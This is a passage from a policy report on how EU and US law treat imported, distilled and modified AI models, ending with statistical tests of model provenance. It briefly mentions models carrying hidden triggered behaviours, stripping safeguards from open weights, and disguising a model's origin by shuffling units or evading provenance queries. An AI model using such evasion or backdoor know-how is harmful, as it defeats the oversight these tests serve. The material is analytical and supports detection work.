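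The rule has a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If four of them each add 30% of the original compute, the final version has taken more than twice as much compute as the original, but none of the four has passed the limit. The original developer remains the provider of the final version, even though it may no longer know much about it.

The Commission expected few companies to reach the limit soon. In its *General FAQ*, it says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Cursor passed the limit within a year. It used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, or nine times the limit. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share of the total compute rose to 85%, which put its compute at 17 times the limit. If Cursor put these models on the European market, it would count as their provider under the test.

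Cursor would also have to count Moonshot's compute to find out whether Composer 2 posed a systemic risk. Composer 2 took about four times as much compute in total as its base model, Kimi, so it would pass the 10²⁵ threshold if Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi uses 32 billion weights for each token, so Moonshot would have needed about 13 trillion training tokens to reach that amount. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Composer 2 may well be above the threshold. If it is, Cursor would have to assess and reduce the risks of a model that Moonshot partly built.

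For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to adjusting the weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute is used to attempt tasks, and the annex does not specify whether those attempts contribute directly. If they don't, these results could change, because companies that rely on reinforcement learning could do a great deal of training before reaching the one-third threshold.

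### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York copied its definition almost word for word from California.

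The developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model doing something such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

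The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This closes a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos saw in the American executive order, because a developer cannot stay under the threshold by stopping pre-training just short of it and doing the rest later. The Act goes further than they recommended, since they would have counted fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute.

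The count is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains an open model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²⁴. If the second company must count the original training run, any fine-tuning of the model makes it a frontier developer. If it counts only its own work, it has reached 5% of the threshold.

The New York definition requires a frontier developer to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power itself, which favours the narrower reading. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not covered. It does not say the same of companies that retrain the models, and Cooley advises those companies to check whether the law applies to them. The European rule is more complicated, but it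 specifies a threshold for companies that modify models.

Neither distillation nor synthetic data appears in New York's definitions. Training the 70-billion-weight student from the earlier example took less than 5% of 10²⁶ operations, even including the compute the teacher used to generate text. If a regulator multiplied the student's compute by ten to account for the full reduction in compute from distillation, the student would exceed the European threshold but still fall below the American ones.

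### The clause New York removed

New York originally addressed distillation directly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition also included any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

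The bill defined distillation broadly. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, describes it as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The original law also required developers to test whether someone could use their model to create another frontier model in a way that would increase the risk of serious harm. It therefore put duties on the developers of both the larger model and the smaller one.

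The example student would have been close to the $5 million limit. Under the Commission's assumptions for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, training the student and generating the teacher's text would take about 2.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $5.2 million. At $1.90 an hour, the same student would cost slightly less than $5 million and would not be covered. A dollar limit also allows more training each year as computing gets cheaper.

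The clause would have covered fewer importers than it seems, because the original duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up whose only model was a $6 million distillation of Claude would have made a frontier model without being a large developer. The clause would mainly have stopped a large laboratory from avoiding the rules for its smaller models.

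Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the distillation clause, the dollar limits, an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

The public explanations concern the law as a whole. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote the governor's objection that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She also wanted to match California, and Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that she first proposed replacing the entire text with California's wording. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because it would save companies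 from following different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues note that some safety advocates thought the changes greatly weakened the law.

No one seems to have given a public reason for removing the distillation clause in particular. It was probably dropped because California had no equivalent. City & State (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened parts of Hochul's proposal before she signed, but the amended law still omits the clause. The law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, but the department probably could not bring distilled models back in, because the legislature wrote the definition of a frontier model into the statute.

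### Counting the teacher

The simplest fix would be to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The example student's total would then be 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above all the thresholds discussed here. But a tiny model that learned almost nothing from the same teacher would also exceed them. Stanford's Alpaca learned from 52,000 answers by an OpenAI model, and counting all of that model's training compute would have put the two in the same class.

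The student's developer also needs to know how much compute was used to train the teacher. Closed laboratories seldom publish this figure, and a company that trains on a downloaded dataset may not know which model wrote it. If the teacher learned from another teacher, the developer would have to decide how far back to count. A full count would also cover nearly every model trained on recent web text, since some of that text is written by models, unless the rule set a minimum amount of model-written text.

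Pistillo and Villalobos propose a more moderate correction, in which regulators account for distillation reducing the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Regulators wouldn't need to know the teacher's exact compute. For the example student, the adjusted figure is 4.6 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold. But if regulators always applied the full factor, the threshold for distilled models would effectively fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 17 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would exceed that, and a single graphics card can run a model of that size.

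Regulators would still have to decide how much teacher-written text makes a model "distilled". Compute may be a poor guide, because DeepSeek's 800,000 examples greatly improved a 32-billion-weight model at mathematics but added very little to its training compute.

Counting the teacher model's compute is easier to defend in Europe than in the American states because a European developer can challenge the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission counted it, a company with a weak student model could submit test results and ask to leave the stricter class, though it would have to prove its case and meet the stricter duties in the meantime. The Commission now excludes the teacher's compute, so it has to find dangerous students itself. Including it would shift the work of finding misclassified models to the companies that know most about them, but small developers might struggle with the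 cost.

New York's abandoned approach avoids most of this arithmetic. A regulator would need to know only that the teacher was a frontier model and that the company had distilled it and spent more than a fixed amount. Distillation would be the hardest of these to prove if the company denied it. The words "similar or equivalent capabilities" would also cause disputes, because a student may match its teacher at programming but fall far behind it in biology.

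### Testing abilities instead

Lawmakers could also regulate a model according to what it can do. California considered this in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A draft from May of that year covered any model, whether distilled or trained from scratch, that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature dropped that test before the final vote. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom said the debate was about whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks.

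Like other product rules, capability tests suit imported capabilities because a regulator doesn't need to know the model's history. But a developer may not know the results until training ends, and it may publish the weights before anyone else tests the model. Benchmarks also become less useful once most leading models score near the top. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, acknowledges this problem but still asks for a capability-based option alongside compute. It supports using compute for now because the amount of training data predicts ability much less reliably, and because developers will have to track their compute anyway.

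Regulators could use both methods, first applying a low compute threshold to identify models large enough to be worth testing, then using the tests to decide which ones need the full set of duties. For distilled models, the compute threshold would have to be well below 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the example student would need a test. Most of the small Qwen adaptations on Hugging Face would involve too little new training to need one, provided that regulators did not count Alibaba's original training compute towards them.

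Under European law, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In principle, the developer of a student model has the full duties once the model reaches that level. But under the Commission's present guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so a developer below the compute limits can have legal duties without having to tell anyone that its model might qualify.

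The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds and add benchmarks through secondary legislation. The guidelines say it may also use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose. A published list of tests would make it harder for a developer to claim it had not known how its model would be classified.

### Designating a model

The Commission can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk, whatever its compute, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include benchmark results and number of users as well as size, data and compute, so an unusually capable or popular distilled model could qualify.

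This is probably the best available way to handle the example student, because the Commission could compare the student's results with the teacher's without working out how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. The developer would have the full duties as soon as the Commission informed it of the decision, and it would have to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. New safeguards alone would not end those duties, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

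Designation is slower than a compute threshold. A developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP takes on duties automatically and may have to report before training ends. Designation starts only after someone has noticed the model, tested it and prepared a case. The developer of a distilled model below the threshold has no duty to report it. It isn't clear whether the Commission has yet designated any model this way.

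The delay matters most when the weights are public. Designation can require the developer to assess its model, improve the next version and report incidents, but it will not change the copies that other companies have already downloaded. Those companies would have new duties only if they modified the model enough to become providers.

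## Who answers in law for a model made abroad

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a developer in Beijing can have duties under it without an office, an employee or a server in Europe. The United States has no comparable federal law for imported models, but its agencies and some states restrict certain models because of who made them.

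### Putting a model on the European market

Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include selling access over the internet, releasing a phone app that contains the model, and uploading the weights to a public site. A company can also place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, by using it for internal work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the Union.

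When Moonshot uploads a Kimi model to Hugging Face and Europeans can download it, the provider is Moonshot, not Hugging Face. A Berlin company that builds the model into a tool for lawyers is responsible for the tool, which the Act treats separately as an "AI system". The company becomes responsible for the model too only if it retrains it heavily enough to pass the one-third limit.

The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before supplying the model there. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

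Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the resulting gap in compliance.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about the data.

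The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing a model already makes it transparent. The second reason is weak because the documentation would cover how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and nobody can recover those facts from the weights. A European company that wants to know how a Chinese model was made therefore has a stronger legal claim to that information when the model is closed.

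To qualify for the exemption, a developer must license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it. The developer can't forbid commercial use, charge for access or require a separate licence above a certain number of users, but it may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. Kimi K2.5 is a borderline case because its licence makes large commercial products display the model's name, and the Commission accepts requirements to give credit but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users.

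The House Homeland Security Committee describes newer Chinese licences with separate agreements for large commercial users. These licences would probably fail the test, so a developer that tried to earn money from its open models through them would have to write the documentation and appoint a European representative.

The exemption also ends if the model poses a systemic risk, but many capable models may stay below the compute threshold for that classification. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Some of the models that importers most want could therefore keep the exemption unless the Commission designates them individually.

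### When a developer excludes Europe

A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the Union. The Chinese company Tencent has done this with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licences exclude the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Someone else may still bring the model in, so the Commission's guidelines set out who is then responsible.

| What the developer did | What happened next | Provider of the model in the EU |
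|---|---|---|
| Supplied the model in the EU | Another company built it into a product | The developer |
| Supplied it only outside the EU, without clearly excluding Europe | Another company sold a product containing it in the EU | The developer |
| Clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU | Another company sold a product containing it in the EU anyway | The company that sold the product |

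In the last two cases, the Commission treats the model as being on the European market from the moment the product is. A developer can therefore become a provider there through a sale it did not know about. To avoid this, it must exclude the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover products meant for sale there. The guidelines describe a company that receives the model outside the Union, but the same reasoning should apply to a European firm that downloads it despite the licence.

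That firm would take on duties it could hardly meet. It would have to document the training of a model it did not train and summarise data it had never seen. The open-source exemption probably wouldn't help, because the developer's licence excludes Europe and so does not let everyone use the model. The firm would also be breaking that licence. The effect is close to a ban on importing the model, and the Commission can enforce it because the firm has staff and money in Europe.

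### Copyright and recital 106

Most of a provider's duties concern the finished model or its paperwork, but the copyright duty concerns how the model was trained. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

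Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under lower copyright standards. This is the Act's clearest case of a process rule for imports.

Suppose a laboratory in Japan trains a model on the archive of a French newspaper that has reserved its rights. Japanese law lets developers copy works for analysis in most cases, even if the owner objects, so the laboratory has probably broken no law. But if it then offers the model in Europe, it should still have respected the newspaper's reservation, according to recital 106 of the EU AI Act.

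Critics can object that copyright is territorial. Each country decides what people may copy within its borders, and recital 106 seems to extend the European decision to Japan. Supporters can answer that the Union is only setting a condition for access to its own market. The laboratory may train however it likes under Japanese law, but it can't sell the result in Europe on better terms than a French competitor that left the archive out. That seems a fair answer on the principle, though it doesn't settle what the law requires.

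Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they aren't binding and can't add duties missing from the articles. On copyright, Article 53 requires only a policy to comply with EU law. The Japanese laboratory could argue that EU copyright law never applied to what it did in Japan, so its policy had nothing to cover. The Commission could reply that the article mentions the reservations specifically and would be nearly useless if developers could avoid it by training abroad. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

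The duty is also hard to apply once a model has been trained. A developer can't take one newspaper's articles out of a finished set of weights, and it may have trained the model before it thought of selling in Europe. The AI Office isn't expected to check a model's training data work by work, so it would mostly examine the policy and the published summary. The newspaper can't sue for breach of a recital, so it would have to bring an ordinary copyright claim, where the location of the copying would matter again.

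### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English court has ruled on whether importing a model can itself infringe copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty's original case included a claim that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its photographs during training. Getty had given up that claim by the time of the trial in 2025 because it accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

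The remaining issue was the import. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports into the United Kingdom an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. For instance, the rule stops importers from selling pirated records pressed in another country.

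Getty argued that the same rule covers a model. It asked the court to imagine that Stability had made the weights in the United Kingdom (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Stability would have had to copy Getty's photographs to do so, and that copying would have infringed Getty's copyright. On this argument, the weights were an infringing copy because of how Stability made them, whether or not they still contained any photographs.

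Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the claim on November 4, 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so downloading a file can count as importing one. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it is a copy of the work, so it was not enough that Getty's photographs had influenced Stable Diffusion's weights during training. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, she found that the weights do not store copies of Getty's images, and therefore rejected the claims about importing and possessing the model.

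The ruling treats a model much as older trade rulings treated steel. The importer isn't responsible for how someone else made the product if it contains no trace of the wrong they did. But the result depended on a finding about one image model. A language model that can recite whole songs or articles might be an infringing copy even under the judge's reading of the law. A week after the ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics.

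Getty received permission to appeal in December. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy, and quotes the judge as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The judge also required the court's order to state that she had not decided whether the training itself infringed copyright, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal's November 2026 hearing. The High Court's ruling stands unless the appeal overturns it.

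If Getty wins, British copyright law would reach a foreign developer's methods more effectively than recital 106 does. Instead of waiting for a regulator to act against the developer, a photographer could sue the model's British importer, which has assets in the country. The importer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy, but a letter from the copyright owner might give it that knowledge. The owner would still have to show that the training would have been unlawful in Britain. Companies that use open-weight models would have good reason to ask where the training data came from, though most developers wouldn't tell them.

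### Enforcing European rules abroad

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information from them, evaluate their models, and ask them to reduce risks or recall a model. European companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. It isn't clear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers against the developer of a Chinese open-weight model.

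The Commission prefers to cooperate with developers. They can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission then concentrates on checking whether they keep to the code. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

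A developer with no staff or property in Europe could ignore all this. The Commission can enforce a fine through member states' courts, but they would find nothing to seize, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to collect a European penalty. Data protection authorities have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs on the web. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the Union and that the fine was unenforceable.

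The representative is supposed to give the AI Office someone to deal with in Europe, but open-source providers don't need one unless their model poses a systemic risk. A recall wouldn't help much either, because the Commission would address it to the provider, and even a cooperative provider can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, not the R1 model itself, which Italians could still download and run on their own machines.

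European regulators have more influence over a foreign developer that wants to do business in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud computing there and could lose customers if it ignored the AI Office. A start-up that only uploads weights has much less to lose. For such models, regulators can reliably enforce only the duties of European companies, such as a firm that imports a model its developer has excluded from Europe.

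### American restrictions by origin

The first American restrictions targeted DeepSeek on government devices. In early 2025 the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia imposed restrictions, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models, according to LexBlog. Virginia's order also applied to contractors using state equipment and to anyone using the state's wireless networks.

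The federal government later went further. A law from December 2025 restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

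DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on security risks from government suppliers. A federal council reviews the evidence against a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

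Most of the reasons in the DeepSeek order concern the company's own service. DHS points out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that it collects personal information when people open accounts, and that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to company systems. It also cites security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this applies to an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The relevant reason there is DHS's warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A model can have a hidden weakness, but the order gives much stronger evidence of flaws in the app than in the weights.

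The wording also leaves unclear which products the order covers. An agency could reasonably treat a product based on one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models as developed using DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the same applies to a model that an American laboratory trained on a public dataset containing a few thousand of R1's answers. The order does not cover products built on Kimi or Qwen, though an agency might have the same worries about them.

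Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, removing a product would prevent critical work. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS does not explain how to count the 60 days. If the count starts on July 24, the order's original release date, the period ended four weeks before the notice was published. A larger practical problem, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026), is that agencies may struggle to find the third-party products that contain DeepSeek.

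Private companies can still use DeepSeek for their own business. The Federal Register rule behind these orders affects systems outside the government only where an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. China's foreign ministry nevertheless objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade.

### Bills and the House recommendations

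In June 2025 John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed broader restrictions in Congress. Their No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to China's Communist Party or other foreign adversaries. MeriTalk reports that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use such a model. According to AP, the bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism. AP also reports that nobody knew how much of this technology the government was using.

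A Senate bill to ban DeepSeek from federal agencies defines it in a way that may leave out versions hosted by other companies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company that High Flyer owns. An American company that hosts DeepSeek's weights under another name could argue that its service came from neither. DHS closed that gap by including third-party products, but agencies now have to find them.

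Another bill, which advanced in September 2026, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies would still choose which models to use. The chairmen of the two House committees concluded in November that information alone would not be enough for government work.

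Their report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones, according to Smalley, include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and set a standard for tracking where models come from. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", they propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They also want an American programme to develop open-weight models.

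These proposals are narrower than the reference to addiction in the report's title suggests. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests' questions, and DoorDash could keep most of its Chinese models, unless they worked on a federal contract or a sensitive system. But federal contractors are a large group, and many would probably find it easier to stop using Chinese models everywhere than to keep two sets of software.

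Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance asked Congress in December to protect access to these models. The group argued that companies across the economy benefit from them, partly through lower costs. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert who spoke to Smalley, doubts that companies will weigh the risks properly on their own. He expects them to choose the cheaper product and ignore its security, as they have done before.

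### Origin and safety

Origin rules are based on who made a model, while safety rules are based on what the model does or how its developer reduced the risks, so a model can pass one and fail the other. A rule against Chinese models excludes one that resists hijacking as well as an American model does, and it allows an American model that helps with cyberattacks as readily as a Chinese one. A Chinese developer can't win back federal customers under such a rule by improving its model's safeguards.

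The best argument for an origin rule is that some risks, such as a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger, don't show up in tests. If the maker may have the opportunity and a motive to hide something, a government can reasonably refuse to put the model in a sensitive system. It only needs to show that it can't check the model well enough and has acceptable alternatives, not that the model is harmful.

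Dependence is another risk that testing a single model would not reveal. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads both its ideology and the models' security weaknesses, even if Beijing does nothing further. This could justify limits on a model that is safe today. But the same argument would also apply to countries that depend on American models, and users of open weights can at least keep the version they have.

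A safety rule is better aimed at misuse. The chairmen's most alarming evidence is about hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they say someone could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly combined a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

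These are good reasons to worry about powerful open weights, but they do little to justify stopping a federal contractor from using a Chinese model to summarise documents. An American purchasing rule would not have affected the attacker in South Korea. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would have been just as useful to the attacker, and the American programme the chairmen propose could eventually produce one. A safety rule would cover that model too, but neither a safety rule nor an origin rule would recall Zhipu's weights.

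Origin rules look simpler to administer, since an official can check a company's address more easily than assess its model. That advantage shrinks when several companies have worked on the same model. Most of the compute used for Cursor's Composer 2.5 was American, but its base model is Chinese. Thinking Machines' Inkling has an American base model and some Chinese training data. A government would have to decide how much foreign contribution makes a model foreign, and a strict threshold would cover a large share of American products.

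The case for an origin rule is therefore strongest for government systems that handle sensitive data, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and agencies can afford a more expensive model. The case is much weaker for the whole economy, where the rule would cost a lot and most uses are as ordinary as Airbnb's. A safety rule would let companies in the wider economy use a cheap foreign model if it passed the same tests as a domestic one.

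An origin rule also depends more on honest records than a rule based on a model's abilities does. A regulator can test a renamed model for dangerous abilities without knowing who made it, but can't enforce a ban on Chinese models without knowing where a model came from. A bill of materials would help only if each supplier knew what its own supplier had used and reported it truthfully. Kimi's role in Composer 2 came out only through a slip, and the next company may be more careful.

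## Technical tests of where a model came from

Researchers have developed several tests of where a model came from, for use when its seller won't say. How much they can prove depends on whether the examiner has the weights of both the model and its suspected source or only the product's answers, and on whether the original developer will help. The tests only link one model to another, and don't show how safe a model is or whether its developer followed any rules.

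### Comparing two sets of weights

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Training changes them, but the finished weights still depend on their starting values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to test whether two models are related. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two models started from separate random numbers. Rejecting it means that one model descends from the other or that both descend from a third.

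The test relies on the order of the units in a layer, which has no effect on what the model does. If someone swaps units 17 and 400 along with all their connections, the model gives the same answers. So when two models are independent, unit 17 of the first is no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the second than unit 400 of the second. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its base.

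A program pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the two orders match. If a layer has h units, and unit i in the first model pairs with unit π(i) in the second, the statistic is

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, r, equals 1 when every unit pairs with its counterpart and is close to 0 when the pairing is random. The program converts r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

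Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related. The test identified all 69, and many of the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. It did not falsely link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random numbers. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

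Ordinary fine-tuning does not hide the relationship between a model and its base. The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues did not test anything as extreme as Cursor's Composer 2, whose adaptation took more compute than training its base model.

Deliberate disguise is more of a problem, because anyone can make the basic test fail by shuffling a model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues' second version pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of connections that a disguiser has to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version can also compare models of different sizes, and it worked even after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee,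 but they behaved as they should on the 141 unrelated pairs of models.

### Testing a model by its answers

Companies rarely hand over the weights of a product, so an examiner usually has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the first token that two models produce after the same prompt. They use short random prompts and avoid ones such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The agreement between a suspected parent and a product is

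μ = (prompts on which both give the same token) / (all prompts)

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure how often the product agrees with control models that can't be its parent. They name a parent only if it agrees with the product significantly more often than every control does.

The method was tested on two collections with more than 600 models in total, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the extra prompts bring out weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of named parents that were correct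 from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents named in the larger collection were correct.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this method can go wrong. Two models from the Pythia family, trained separately on nearly the same text, agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on only 77%. The agreement test would have wrongly classified the separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000. The prompts came from text that both models had probably seen in training, which may have made the error worse than it would have been with random prompts. But large laboratories all train on much of the same web text, so similar mistakes are likely in practice.

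Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem by using the order of the training data. Models memorize text better when it appears late in training, and developers normally shuffle the text first. The order is therefore random, and even a model trained independently on exactly the same text can't reflect it.

To run the test, the developer of the base model samples passages from that model's training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The developer then divides each probability by the one an unrelated reference model assigns, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these ratios and the passages' positions in the training order. It should be positive if the suspect model was derived from the base model and close to zero if it was developed independently.

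The researchers applied this test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they had also become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model was mislabeled. Its label indicates that its training text contained no duplicate documents, but what the model had memorized matched the order of the text with duplicates.

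The correlation is tiny, so the examiner needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a cheap OpenAI model. A bigger obstacle is that normally only the base model's developer knows the training order. To prove that an American product contains Kimi, an American regulator would need Moonshot's records. Moonshot might cooperate to enforce its licence, but other Chinese developers may have no reason to help.

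*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the suspect product. The examiner designs the queries using the base model's token probabilities, which anyone can compute from published weights. The method assumes that the seller has not set up the product to recognise the queries and change its answers. Nikolić and colleagues also leave out deliberate evasion. This is a serious gap, because a seller that wants to hide a base model has an obvious reason to try evasion.

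### Watermarks that pass to the student

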